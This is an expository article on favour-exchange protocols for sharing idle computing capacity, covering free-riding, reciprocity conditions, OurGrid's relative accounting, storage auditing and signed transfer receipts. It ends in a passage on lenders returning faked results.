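# Reciprocal resource sharing between computers: how favour-exchange protocols sustain cooperation without central control

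## Why computers lend spare capacity, and why some only take

In reciprocal resource sharing, independently owned computers lend one another idle processing power, memory or storage, and each owner gives preference to those who have lent to it before. Each participant, called a peer, can be a single desktop machine or a whole site, as long as it can both borrow and lend. Capacity lent to another peer is called a favour, and its value is the work done for the borrower. No central authority assigns the machines, so each owner decides whom to help. A peer that lends its spare capacity under the agreed rules is called a collaborator, while one that borrows and never lends is called a free-rider.

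Sharing makes sense because demand for computing comes in bursts. A site that buys enough machines for its busiest week leaves most of them idle for the rest of the year, while one that buys for an average week runs short at the peak. Falcão, Brasileiro and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivising Resource Sharing in Federated Clouds*, describe organisations that rent from public clouds at their peaks but have idle hardware at other times. They propose that owners of private clouds form a federation and exchange the idle hours instead. *Exchange of Services in Networks* (2015) describes the same trade in communities that share WiFi connections and mobile data. In all these cases, the gain depends on participants having their peaks at different times.

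Borrowed machines are well suited to jobs made of many independent tasks, which computer scientists call bags of tasks. Examples include parameter sweeps, which run one model under thousands of different settings, and Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation with random inputs. *Discouraging Free Riding in a Peer-to-Peer CPU-Sharing Grid*, by Andrade, Brasileiro and colleagues, describes OurGrid, a system they designed for such jobs. If an owner reclaims a machine halfway through, the borrower loses one task and runs it again elsewhere, whereas a simulation whose parts must exchange results at every step would stall. Bags of tasks can also use almost any amount of capacity, because a user with machines to spare can run copies of unfinished tasks on several of them and keep whichever result arrives first. Andrade and colleagues call such users eager consumers, meaning that they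 always benefit from another processor.

### Four labs and four measures

Suppose four labs, A, B, C and D, are in different time zones. Each lab's day has two busy periods and two quiet ones, all six hours long. In each busy period, a lab needs 80 more processor-hours than its machines can supply, where a processor-hour is one processor working for one hour. In each quiet period, ten of its processors are idle, which leaves 60 processor-hours unused.

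| Period | Busy labs | Quiet labs |
|---|---|---|
| Night | A and D | B and C |
| Morning | A and B | C and D |
| Afternoon | B and C | A and D |
| Evening | C and D | A and B |

Suppose every lab lends all its idle capacity, split evenly between the two busy labs. In each period, the busy labs request 160 processor-hours and the quiet labs offer 120. Contention is the capacity requested divided by the capacity offered, so here it is 1.33. Some requests go unmet whenever contention is above 1, and capacity is left over when it is below 1.

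Over a day, each lab requests 160 processor-hours, receives 120 and lends 120. Its satisfaction, the capacity received divided by the capacity requested, is 0.75. Its fairness ratio, the capacity received divided by the capacity provided, is 1. Falcão and colleagues use both measures and take 1 as the ideal for each, though they expect the fairness ratio to settle at 1 only in the long run.

If D keeps borrowing but stops lending, the supply in the morning and the afternoon falls by half. The results for the day, in processor-hours, are as follows.

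| Lab | Requested | Lent | Received | Satisfaction | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 120 | 90 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| B | 160 | 120 | 60 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| C | 160 | 120 | 90 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| D | 160 | 0 | 120 | 0.75 | undefined (nothing lent) |

D receives the same amount as before. The other three bear the whole loss, and B bears half of it because both of its busy periods fall when D is quiet. Contention over the day rises to 640/360, or 1.78. The free-rider share, ε, is the fraction of lent capacity that goes to free-riders. Here it is 120 of 360 processor-hours, or 0.33. Andrade and colleagues define ε as the probability that a collaborator's spare capacity goes to a free-rider. This includes cases where the lender cannot tell a free-rider from a collaborator and cases where only free-riders are asking.

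### The donation game

The donation game is a standard game-theory model of D's position, and *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* treats it as the most basic illustration of reciprocity. Two players each decide whether to help the other. If only one helps, the helper loses c and the other player gains b, where b is larger than c. If both help, each gains b − c. If neither helps, each gets 0.

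In a single encounter, a player does better by withholding, whatever the other player does. Withholding yields b instead of b − c if the other player helps, and 0 instead of −c if the other player withholds. But if both withhold, each gets 0, although each would have had b − c if both had helped. The game is therefore a form of the prisoner's dilemma.

The strength of the temptation depends on c, which varies a good deal between networks. Andrade and colleagues assume that a donor loses a fixed fraction, between 0 and 1, of what the recipient gains. Falcão and colleagues assume that lending on desktop grids has a cost so low that a collaborator can ignore it, because the owners bought the machines for in-house work and would otherwise leave them idle. For private clouds, which run on dedicated machines, they warn that staff, energy and floor space may add up to a cost that the owner notices.

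### Free-riding on Gnutella

The best-known measurement of free-riding comes from Gnutella, a network in which users downloaded files directly from one another's computers and got no reward for offering files. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) sampled the network's messages over 24 hours and concluded that almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of sharing hosts returned nearly half of all responses. They counted 22,084 of 33,335 peers (66%) sharing nothing, then raised the figure to 69% to allow for computers whose network set-up blocked some transfers. Because Gnutella hid the origin of each search, they could not measure how much each user downloaded, and some of those who shared nothing may have taken little.

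Later counts disagree sharply. Feldman and Chuang's 2005 survey, *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, reports that 85% of Gnutella peers shared nothing that year, a figure taken from *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine, 2005). In June 2005, Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie obtained file lists from about 410,000 peers for *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network* (2005) and found that only 15% shared nothing. Their crawler reached fewer than a fifth of the 2.2 million peers it detected; many of the rest had left or were behind firewalls. Even so, the two figures are compatible only if practically every peer the crawler missed shared nothing. Zhao and colleagues speculate that faster home connections and encouragement from software vendors had made users more willing to share.

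Designers can't assume that any of these percentages hold for a computing network, because a user who uploads a song still has it, whereas a processor-hour is gone once lent. The Gnutella counts do show that free-riding can be common where nothing discourages it, and that its measured extent can differ several-fold between studies of the same network.

### Ways to bring owners to lend

One remedy is to have a central scheduler, rather than the owners, collect every request and offer and assign the machines. Falcão and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted central scheduler can shut out free-riders and find the best match between providers and consumers. In the example, it would put D's idle processors to work and restore everyone's satisfaction to 0.75. But all four labs would have to accept its authority over their hardware, and it would need reliable information about what each has idle.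 Four departments of one university might agree to that. For owners who don't answer to a common authority, Falcão and colleagues prefer a decentralised design, which they consider easier to deploy and extend, although it makes partners harder to find and security harder to achieve.

Under a payment scheme, owners still decide whether to lend, but they charge for it. A busy lab buys processor-hours, a quiet lab earns by selling them, and a lab that never sells eventually has to bring in money from outside. Prices can also reflect urgency or scarce hardware, which a plain exchange of hours cannot. But Andrade and colleagues note that payment requires secure electronic cash, electronic banking and auditing of the service delivered, and in 2004 they judged these requirements the greatest obstacle to a grid economy. Feldman and Chuang likewise found payment schemes flexible but seemingly impractical.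 They add that even when money moves freely, a buyer may not know the seller's true costs and may be unable to see whether the seller did the work. Credits that a peer earns from one partner and can spend with any other need less machinery than money, but somebody must still keep the accounts honest.

Pure volunteering works without any incentive mechanism if users are generous enough. Feldman and Chuang describe a model in which each user contributes if their generosity is at least as great as the current burden of contributing, which is the inverse of the fraction of users who contribute. The burden is 2 when half of users contribute and 10 when a tenth do, so each person who stops raises it for the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that generosity is spread evenly between 0 and some maximum m. If a fraction x contributes, the burden is 1/x, and the fraction of users at least that generous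 is 1 − 1/(mx). The system is in balance when this equals x, or x² − x + 1/m = 0, which has a real solution only if m is at least 4. At m = 4 half the users contribute and at m = 5 about 72% can, but at m = 3.9 contribution falls to zero. A volunteer network may therefore run well for years and then fail after a slight drop in generosity.

Reciprocity requires less generosity than volunteering and less machinery than payment. Each peer records how others have behaved and helps accordingly, so a peer that withholds help now receives less later. In the example, if A, B and C serve one another first and give D only what remains, D's daily intake falls from 120 processor-hours to 80, while A's and C's each rise from 90 to 110. B gains nothing because it never competes with D. The free-rider share drops from 0.33 to 0.22. Reciprocity works only if peers meet repeatedly and recognise one another,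 and if a lender at some point needs what the borrower has.

### Tit-for-tat, direct and indirect reciprocity

Under tit-for-tat, the simplest reciprocal rule, a player helps at the first encounter and then copies the other player's previous move. Against a tit-for-tat player, someone who never helps gains b once and nothing afterwards, while someone who always helps nets b − c every round. If b = 3 and c = 1, the player who never helps gets 3 in total, while the player who always helps gets 2 per round and is ahead by the second round.

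Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Contestants submitted programs, and each program played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the second contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Another 31% went to a program by Otto Borufsen that behaves much like tit-for-tat but can break out of mutual retaliation. Knight and colleagues also found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries performed strongly against more varied opponents and under noise, where moves sometimes go wrong.

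Noise matters for computers because a crashed machine looks from outside much like one whose owner refuses to help, and one accidental refusal between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long run of retaliation. Tit-for-tat also has a mixed record in working software. BitTorrent, a system for distributing large files, uses a tit-for-tat scheme among users downloading the same file. Feldman and Chuang cite one study that measured more cooperation on BitTorrent than on other file-sharing networks, and another in which a free-rider finished its download as quickly as a contributor.

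Tit-for-tat is a form of direct reciprocity, in which a peer helps those who have helped it and uses only the record of its own dealings. The Network of Favors, OurGrid's protocol, works on the same principle. Under indirect reciprocity, a peer helps those who have helped others, and relies on information from third parties to identify them. For example, C may serve A because of a report that A has served B.

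The choice between direct reciprocity and reputation depends largely on what information peers can obtain and trust. In *On the Impacts of Transitive Indirect Reciprocity on P2P Cloud Federations*, Falcão, Neto and colleagues argue that the main advantage of direct reciprocity is that a peer relying only on its own history cannot be misled by false reports. Because that history grows slowly, they recommend direct reciprocity for small and medium-sized communities whose members meet often and trade the same type of resource. Reputations spread faster and let a newcomer judge peers it has never met, which suits large networks where the same two peers seldom meet twice, but dishonest peers can collude to praise themselves or accuse others.

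The four labs are well placed for direct reciprocity because, in every pair, each lab is sometimes busy while the other is quiet. For example, A can help D in the evening and find out the next morning whether D returns the favour.

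## Checking whether reciprocity can work in a given network

Some networks cannot sustain favour exchange under any protocol. A designer can often identify them by calculation, using only rough estimates of how often the same two peers deal with each other, how long peers stay, how much a peer gives up by lending, and how demand compares with supply.

### The pairwise condition

Take two players of the donation game, in which helping costs c and gives the other player b. Suppose that after each meeting they meet again with probability w, so that they can expect 1/(1 − w) meetings in all. If both play tit-for-tat, each earns (b − c)/(1 − w) in total, whereas a player who never helps gets only the initial b. Tit-for-tat is therefore the better reply when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

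w > c/b.

If the lender loses a tenth of what the borrower gains, the two need a better than one-in-ten chance of meeting again. No amount of repetition helps if the lender loses as much as the borrower gains. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) puts the limit at exactly b/c = 1, where b is the borrower's gain and c is the lender's loss, because there is then no surplus for reciprocity to enforce.

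This condition assumes that the partner reciprocates. A tit-for-tat player who meets a free-rider loses c at the first meeting and gets nothing back. If only a fraction x of potential partners play tit-for-tat, joining them is worthwhile when x exceeds c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)). With c/b = 0.1, this threshold is 11% at w = 0.5 and 44% at w = 0.2, so a network where peers seldom meet again needs many members who reciprocate from the start.

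The donation game also lets both players help at every meeting, whereas two computers usually meet because one is busy and the other idle. Suppose A is the borrower in a fraction s of its meetings with B and the lender in the rest, and that one refusal ends the exchange for good. When B asks for a favour, A pays c now to keep the future meetings, of which it can expect w/(1 − w). Each is worth sb − (1 − s)c to A on average. Lending pays A if the total exceeds c, which works out as

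w > c/(s(b + c)).

With c/b = 0.1 and equal roles (s = 0.5), w must exceed 0.18 instead of 0.10. If A borrows in only a fifth of the meetings, w must exceed 0.45. If A borrows in fewer than one in eleven, A never gains from lending to B, however long the two stay in contact. The simple condition w > c/b is therefore a minimum, and a pair with lopsided needs requires a much higher w.

### How often two peers meet in a network

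Few designers know w directly, but they can estimate it from two other numbers. Let p be the probability that a given pair meets in a round, and δ the probability that the relationship survives from one round to the next. A relationship ends when a peer leaves, changes identity or loses its records. After a meeting, the pair must first survive to the next round. It then either meets, with probability p, or has to wait again with the same prospects as before. So w = δ(p + (1 − p)w), and solving for w gives

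w = δp/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

If p = 0.001, a pair meets about once in a thousand rounds. With δ = 0.999, relationships last about a thousand rounds and w is about 0.50. With δ = 0.99, they last about a hundred rounds and w falls to about 0.09, which is too low to meet even the minimum condition when c/b = 0.1. If a round is an hour, peers stay for about six weeks in the first case and four days in the second.

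The value of p can easily be as low as 0.001. Suppose a network has 1,000 peers, half of them busy at any time, and each idle peer lends to one busy peer picked at random. For a given pair, A is idle while B is busy a quarter of the time, and A then picks B with probability 1/500. Adding the reverse case gives p = 0.001. Doubling the number of peers halves p, so a network that works with a hundred members can fail with several thousand, even if its members behave the same way.

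Wider borrowing has the opposite effect. Andrade (2004), in *Reputação Autônoma como Incentivo à Colaboração no Compartilhamento de Recursos Computacionais*, a master's dissertation on OurGrid, points out that users who can always use more processors try to borrow from as many peers as possible. They learn how others behave sooner than users who contact a few providers at a time. If each lender in the example divides its capacity among ten borrowers, p rises to 0.01, and w is about 0.50 even with δ = 0.99. Each favour is smaller, but its cost and benefit shrink together. Lenders that favour past partners also meet them more often than they would by random choice. The four labs have no difficulty here, because every pair can exchange favours every day, so w equals δ when a round is one day.

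Pairs that fail the condition can still cooperate if refusing a favour ends more than one relationship. Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, analyse societies in which any two people interact too seldom to sustain an exchange of favours on their own, but someone who refuses a favour may lose several relationships at once. In their model, any two people who exchange favours in a locally robust arrangement must have a friend in common.

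The pair with δ = 0.99 can expect only 0.099 further meetings. By the same arithmetic, with equal roles, the relationship is worth about 0.045b to each peer, less than the 0.1b a peer gives up to do a favour. A peer that would lose three such relationships by refusing would lose about 0.13b, so it does better to help. But this requires the other two peers to learn of the refusal, and under direct reciprocity each peer knows only its own dealings.

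### The population condition

Even where peers meet often enough, lenders may fail to tell collaborators from free-riders. Andrade and colleagues worked out how much capacity lenders can mistakenly give to free-riders before free-riding benefits a peer more than lending. Their result covers any scheme that gives known collaborators priority, however it identifies them.

Let there be n peers, of which a fraction f are free-riders, and consider one favour that is worth u to whoever receives it. It costs the donor vu, so v is the same ratio as c/b. The favour goes to a free-rider with probability ε. Collaborators as a group then expect to gain (1 − ε)u and lose vu, while free-riders expect to gain εu. Dividing by the number of peers in each group, the average collaborator does better if

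(1 − ε − v)u/((1 − f)n) > εu/(fn).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

ε < (1 − v)f.

Suppose 50 of 100 peers are free-riders and v is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.45. The collaborators lend 100 processor-hours in total. If ε is 0.05, they get back 95 and bear a cost equivalent to 10, for a net gain of 1.7 each, while the free-riders get 0.1 each. If ε is 0.5, the collaborators gain 0.8 each and the free-riders get 1.0 each.

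Lenders choosing at random would produce an ε of 0.5, since half the peers are free-riders. Random choice always gives an ε of about f, which is above the threshold whenever v is greater than zero. To get below the threshold, lenders must give the average free-rider less than 1 − v times what it would receive under random choice. When v is 0.1, that means a cut of more than 10%.

The threshold becomes stricter as free-riders become rarer. With v = 0.1, it is 0.45 when half the peers are free-riders, 0.09 when a tenth are and 0.009 when one in a hundred is. A network that leaks 2% of its capacity to free-riders is well below the threshold in the first two cases but above it in the third, because so few free-riders share the leaked capacity that each does better than a collaborator. Unless ε falls along with f, free-riding declines to a low level and stays there.

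### Averages and individual choices

The population condition compares the average collaborator with the average free-rider, but an owner deciding whether to lend needs to know how changing policy would affect their own result. In a small network, the two comparisons can give different answers. In the four-lab example, D free-rides, so f is 0.25. When the others serve one another first, ε is 0.22, and collaborators do better on average only if v is below 0.11. Suppose v is 0.2. After costs, A and C each net 86 processor-hours a day and B nets 36, an average of 69, while D gets 80. D does better than the average collaborator, but would do better still by lending, because it would receive 120 and bear a cost of 24, netting 96. B would lose by free-riding, because A and C could then use everything that anyone lent and B would get nothing. All four labs do better by lending.

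In a large network of similar peers, one peer's change of policy barely affects the totals, so the two comparisons give the same result. They differ again when one peer is far bigger than the rest. In one case in Andrade's dissertation, a very large peer joins a network that is short of capacity. When idle, it could meet every outstanding request, but the others could never repay it, even by lending it everything they have. It gains by free-riding, but the others eventually detect this and continue sharing among themselves.

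Andrade and colleagues also assume that peers gradually switch to whichever strategy benefits them more. From this they conclude that free-riding dies out if ε drops below the threshold at some point and stays there. The proof doesn't cover what happens before that point. In a new network the ledgers are empty, so lenders can do little better than choose at random, and free-riders have the advantage for a while. If owners react slowly, the ledgers have time to fill. If most owners stop lending after a disappointing first week, there are no favours to record, and anyone who resumes lending alone gets nothing in return. A constant stream of newcomers has a similar effect, since lenders keep meeting peers they have no record of.

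Many owners may ignore payoffs or consider other things as well. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and Chuang, 2004) models users much like the volunteers described earlier, who weigh their generosity against the burden of contributing. Generous users keep lending even when free-riding would give them a higher payoff, so we can still use the ε condition to tell which policy has the higher payoff, but no longer to predict how many peers will adopt it.

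### When borrowers can use only so much

The derivation also relies on eager consumers, who gain from every extra processor. A user whose program cannot be split into many parallel tasks has no use for a hundred processors, and someone who needs a particular software package needs it only once. When borrowers can use only a limited amount, collaborators may all be satisfied while some capacity is still idle. The remainder then goes to free-riders, even if every lender can identify them.

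*When can an autonomous reputation scheme discourage free-riding ...?*, a companion study by Andrade, Mowbray and colleagues (2004), works out what happens then. In the full version, an appendix to Andrade's dissertation, each peer is busy with probability ρ and can use at most C units of capacity while busy. A collaborator that is not busy offers D units. The analysis starts with a perfect ranking, with every collaborator ahead of every free-rider, and distinguishes three cases.

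| Case | Supply and demand | Outcome under a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Famine | Collaborators request at least as much as they offer | Free-riders get nothing, and lending pays |
| Middle case | Collaborators leave some capacity over, but not enough for all the free-riders | Lending pays only if enough free-riders share the remainder |
| Glut | Supply covers every request | Everyone gets all they want, only lenders bear a cost, and free-riding pays |

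On average a collaborator offers D(1 − ρ) per round and requests Cρ, so the condition for famine is

D(1 − ρ) ≤ Cρ.

This condition does not depend on the proportion of free-riders. A free-rider that starts lending becomes a collaborator, so it adds to both the supply and the demand that has priority. A network that starts in famine therefore stays in famine as its free-riders convert, and eventually no free-riders are left.

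In the middle case, free-riding never disappears. Free-riders receive whatever the collaborators cannot use, so ε equals 1 − Cρ/(D(1 − ρ)), which also does not depend on f. Suppose peers are busy 90% of the time, use 1 unit when busy and offer 10 when idle. Collaborators then offer an average of 1 unit per round and request 0.9, so ε is 0.1. If v is 0.4, lending is worthwhile only while f is above 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. If half the peers free-ride at first, that share would fall to about one in six and stay there. If lending is so burdensome that v exceeds 0.9, it is not worthwhile at any f, and the collaborators die out. In a glut, free-riding spreads until capacity is no longer plentiful, which puts the network in the middle case.

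Andrade and colleagues checked these predictions by simulating a simple local ranking alongside a perfect one. They tried 54 combinations, with C at nine times D, equal to D and a tenth of D, and with low and high values of ρ, f and v. The analysis predicted that lending would pay in 36 of them. With local rankings it paid in 35, and in 29 of those the local ranking performed almost as well as the perfect one. The one combination where lending failed to pay as predicted had C = 9D, ρ = 0.1, f = 0.25 and v = 0.4. In that case supply and collaborators' demand are equal on average, so chance leaves a surplus in many rounds, and with few free-riders and a high cost of lending, even a small surplus can stop lending from paying. Even with the perfect ranking, lending only roughly broke even. In these simulations the ratio of demand to supply mattered far more than the quality of the ranking.

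Averages over time can also hide surpluses that free-riders can use. With D free-riding, the other three labs request 480 processor-hours a day and offer 360, which looks like famine. But at night A is the only busy lender. It needs 80 processor-hours while B and C offer 120, so D takes the remaining 40. The same happens in the evening, when C is the only busy lender. A designer should compare supply and demand period by period, and count only the requests of peers that lend. Overall contention includes free-riders' requests, so it can be well above 1 even when free-riders do well. Where lenders' demand falls short of supply, they may have to offer less than they have idle.

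All of this assumes that any borrower can use any lender's capacity. Andrade and colleagues note that this is reasonable for generic processor time, bandwidth or storage, but not for files, since only peers that hold a song can serve a request for it. They suggest treating each popular file as its own small network, in which all copies are interchangeable. Designers of computing networks can do the same with types of hardware and apply the conditions to each type separately. A site that lends graphics processors to partners with only old office machines may never receive anything it can use, in which case s is zero and no value of w is high enough. Such a site needs some way for a third party to return its favours.

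### A checklist

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* gives the biologist Robert Trivers's conditions for direct reciprocity: helping must burden the helper little and benefit the recipient a lot, the two must be likely to meet again, and there must be trust. In computing networks, reciprocity also depends on how well the hardware matches the jobs and when demand occurs. The hardware match is the easiest condition to check, because an inventory of machines and typical jobs is enough. The burden of lending is the hardest to estimate, so it is worth repeating the calculations with a pessimistic value.

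| Condition | What to estimate | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated meetings | p and δ for a typical pair, and from them w | w below 2c/(b + c), the minimum for a pair with equal roles |
| Alternating need | The share s of meetings in which each peer is the borrower | Important lenders with s near or below c/(b + c) |
| Matching resources | Which jobs each site's machines can run for the others | Sites that can help others but cannot use what others offer |
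| Contention | Lenders' own requests divided by what they offer, hour by hour | Long periods below 1 |
| Low cost of giving | v, including staff time, energy and disruption to the owner's work | v near or above 1 − ε/f |

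## Measuring a favour and checking that it was done

A peer must assign a number to each favour it receives before it can rank other peers by those favours. Under direct reciprocity, it must base that number on what it can observe itself, because the lender has an incentive to overstate what it did.

### Machine time and how lenders inflate it

The simplest measure is time. If B's machine works on A's tasks for an hour, A can record an hour received and B an hour given, each using its own clock. Cirne, Brasileiro and colleagues (2006) considered this measure for OurGrid in *Labs of the World, Unite!!!* but rejected it because a lender can earn more credit by running several tasks on one processor at once.

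Suppose one of B's processors takes 20 minutes to run each of A's tasks. In an hour it completes three tasks, and A credits B with 60 minutes. If B presents the processor as two, each task runs at half speed and takes 40 minutes. The processor still completes three tasks an hour on average, but A now appears to have used two machines for an hour and credits B with 120 minutes. B could also lend the second slot to another peer, so that two peers owe it favours at once.

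The practice also wastes capacity. When the tasks sharing a machine don't all fit in its memory, the machine spends much of its time moving data to and from disk. Slower tasks are also more likely to be lost, because OurGrid kills any foreign task on a machine when its owner needs the machine. Even without cheating, time is a poor measure, because a processor half as fast earns twice as much credit for the same task.

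### Relative accounting

OurGrid's solution is for the borrower to compare the lender's machines with its own. When B has worked on A's tasks for a time t, A enters

credit = t × e(A)/e(B),

where e(A) is the average time A's tasks take on A's own machines and e(B) is their average time on B's. If tasks take 10 minutes at home and 20 minutes at B, 60 minutes of B's time earn 60 × 10/20 = 30 minutes. If B passes one processor off as two and tasks slow to 40 minutes, the 120 minutes that B appears to provide earn 120 × 10/40, which is again 30.

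The two results match because t is the number of completed tasks multiplied by e(B), so e(B) cancels, leaving the number of completed tasks times the time each would have taken at home. B gains nothing by splitting a processor, and loses if the tasks slow each other down. If they take 50 minutes each instead of 40, B earns only 24 for the same 120 minutes.

Each peer records the favours it gives and receives in terms of time on its own machines. Suppose A's machines are twice as fast as B's and each lends the other a processor for an hour. A enters 60 minutes given and 30 received, so B owes it 30. B enters 60 given and 120 received, so it owes A 60. These debts are equal because a minute on B's machines is worth half a minute on A's. Neither peer has to send the other any information. *Relative autonomous accounting for peer-to-peer Grids* (2007) adds that peers need no certificate authority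 to vouch for identities, but that every borrower must also be a lender, since a borrower without machines has no basis for comparison.

The method also requires each job to run some of its tasks at home. Cirne and colleagues consider this reasonable because an owner's jobs take priority on the owner's machines. A more serious problem is that e(A) and e(B) are averages over different tasks. Suppose A happens to keep tasks that take 15 minutes each and sends B shorter ones that would take 5 minutes at home but take 10 at B. An hour of B's time is then credited as 60 × 15/10 = 90 minutes, although A could have done the same work in 30. Assigning tasks at random reduces these errors, and they tend to even out over many jobs.

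Cirne and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid of 20 peers, each with 25 machines whose speeds varied up to fourfold. Ten of the peers ran two tasks on every machine, so that each peer appeared to have 50 machines of half the speed. Jobs of 250 tasks arrived often enough to use all the grid's capacity on average. When the accounting used the true amount of work, splitting made almost no difference to how long a peer waited for its jobs. Under time accounting, the peers that split their machines got faster service. Under relative accounting, the peers that did not split had an advantage of around 10%, a small error that discourages splitting. But the test covers only one kind of misbehaviour, in simulations run by OurGrid's own designers, and it assumes that lenders return correct results.

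### Several resources in one ledger

Relative accounting also partly covers memory, because a lender that promises more memory than it has will complete fewer tasks. Storage and data transfer need their own units, such as gigabyte-days and gigabytes. Both sides can count these, but their counts may differ if, for example, one starts timing storage when an upload begins and the other when it ends. Mihoob and Molina-Jimenez (2009) argue in *A Peer to Peer Protocol for Online Dispute Resolution over Storage Consumption* that provider and consumer can resolve most such conflicts online, without going to court. Peers that use their counts only for private rankings can leave small differences unresolved.

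To combine several resources, a peer needs rates of exchange between them. In *Seleção de portfólio no contexto de grades P2P multisserviço*, a doctoral thesis on grids that share several services, Coêlho (2010) points out that each peer values costs and benefits differently, according to its interests and how it operates. A peer can therefore set its own rates. In the following example, lab A records what it receives from B at its worth to A, and what it gives B at its cost to A, both in hours of A's own processors.

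| Service | Amount | A's rate per unit | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing received | 40 processor-hours | 1.00 | +40 |
| Memory received | 100 gigabyte-hours | 0.10 | +10 |
| Storage given | 500 gigabyte-days | 0.02 | −10 |
| Data transfer given | 200 gigabytes | 0.05 | −10 |

A's balance is +30, so it owes B. Suppose B is short of disk space and has processors to spare. In its own units, it might value the storage and transfer it received at 50 and the processing and memory it gave at 15. Its balance is +35, so it concludes that it owes A. Each lab gives the other priority, and both are right to, because each received something it lacked in exchange for something it could easily spare. If both had used the same values for each resource, at most one of them could have owed the other.

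*Smarter Heuristics for Business-Driven Services Selection in Multi-services P2P Grids* (Coêlho and Brasileiro, 2010) defines a peer's profit in the same way, as the benefit of the services it consumes minus the cost of those it provides. When others compete for its services, a peer in this model gives priority to whichever peer it owes most. *On the impact of choice in multi-service P2P grids* (Coelho, Ditarso and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier work showing that reciprocation can prevent free-riding in such a grid.

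A peer must now choose which services to offer, and its profit depends heavily on that choice. It can't calculate the best selection in practice, because that depends on what the other peers will want. Coêlho and Brasileiro therefore let each peer improve its selection in small steps. In their simulations, this method never did worse than the best earlier one, and it did up to 281% better when resources were plentiful, mainly because the earlier methods offered services that would never be profitable. Even so, Coêlho found that the selections were far from the best possible. Where a few services account for most of the demand, a designer may do better to fix a short list.

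### Storage records that others can audit

Lent storage remains in use for weeks or months, so other peers have time to check it. *Enforcing Fair Sharing of Peer-to-Peer Resources*, by Ngan, Wallach and Druschel, describes a scheme in which every peer must publish a signed usage file listing the capacity it offers, the files it holds for others, and its own files that others hold. A peer may store more on other peers only while its offered capacity exceeds the total size of its own files already stored there, counting every copy. A peer that offers 100 gigabytes and has three copies of 30 gigabytes stored elsewhere can store another 10 gigabytes.

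When A wants to store a file with B, B first reads A's usage file to check that A has room. A then adds the file to its list of files held elsewhere, and B adds it to its list of files held for others. A could lie by leaving the file out, so B rereads A's list at random times, using an intermediary to hide its identity from A. If the entry is missing, A is no longer counting the file in its usage, and B may delete it.

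A could also claim more capacity than it has. Other peers would then try to store files in the space it doesn't have, so A would have to add false entries to make that space look full. To catch these, every peer occasionally picks another at random and checks that each file the chosen peer claims to hold appears in the owner's list. A group of cheats can confirm one another's false entries, but at least one peer in the chain must have records that don't balance. Because that peer signed its usage file, Ngan and colleagues call the file a "signed confession", which others can use to expel the peer.

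If each honest peer audits one random peer per period and few peers are conspiring, the peer whose audit would expose the conspiracy has about a 37% chance of escaping audit in any given period. The chance of discovery within three periods is about 95%. By the same calculation, it drops to 83% if 40% of peers are conspiring, since conspirators don't report one another.

Balanced records don't prove that the files still exist, so the peers that hold copies of a file challenge one another to compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of a few of the file's blocks, chosen at random. A peer that has deleted its copy cannot answer without asking another holder for the data, and the challenger has already told the other holders to report such requests.

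Ngan and colleagues simulated 10,000 peers storing 285 files each, with a random audit every day and more frequent checks on existing partners. Traffic per peer hardly changed as the network grew, but it rose in proportion to the number of files. All the simulated peers were honest, so the simulation measured how much traffic auditing creates but not how many cheats it would catch. Unlike relative accounting, the scheme needs digital signatures that every peer can verify.

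The threat of deletion works only for storage. Ngan, Nandi and colleagues note in *On designing incentives-compatible peer-to-peer systems* that bandwidth is gone once it is used, so peers can only be punished with worse service in future. For bandwidth they return to a private ledger, in which each peer counts what it has sent to and received from each partner.

### Signed receipts for data transfer

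A private count is enough when only the two partners need to know about a transfer, but the sender needs proof if a third party must also believe it took place. Private BitTorrent communities need such proof because they admit only users who maintain a certain ratio of uploads to downloads, and the users report these figures themselves. *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* (Wicht, Tong and colleagues, 2025) replaces these reports with receipts.

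BitTorrent divides a file into pieces and publishes a hash of each in advance. The downloader checks each piece it receives against the published hash, then signs a receipt naming the file, the piece, the sender and the current time period. The sender collects these receipts and submits them to the tracker, the server that runs the community. The tracker verifies the signatures, credits the sender and charges each downloader. It rejects receipts that are too old or have already been submitted, so a sender cannot claim twice for one piece.

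Signing a receipt takes 0.84 milliseconds per piece. For a 1-gigabyte download at 1 megabyte per second in 2-megabyte pieces, signing adds 0.43 seconds to a download time of about 1,000 seconds. The total slowdown was 4.2%, nearly all of it from waiting for receipts to travel between the two computers. From simulated downloads, Wicht and colleagues estimate that the overhead is below 5% for typical piece sizes. It is higher on fast connections with small pieces. At 20 megabytes per second, a 256-kilobyte piece arrives every 12.8 milliseconds, which leaves little time to exchange a receipt.

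A receipt proves that the holder of a certain key signed for a piece, but not that anyone wanted the data. Two colluding users can send each other files to generate receipts. A downloader can also take a piece and refuse to sign. The sender then loses credit for that piece and stops serving that downloader.

Receipts prove even less when the favour is computation. The downloader can check a piece of a file against its already public hash, but a borrower usually sends out a task because it doesn't have the answer. A signed receipt for a finished task shows that the borrower received a result, which may be wrong.

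### False results

Cirne and colleagues acknowledge that the Network of Favors gives lenders a reason to fake work, because a lab that returns invented results can quickly put others in its debt. Relative accounting increases the reward for faking. Suppose a task takes A's machine ten minutes and B's machine 20. If B returns an invented answer after one minute, A's formula rates B's machine as ten times faster than A's. B then earns 600 minutes of credit for an hour of invented answers, compared with 60 under time accounting. A could reject suspiciously fast results, but B could avoid detection by waiting before it replies.

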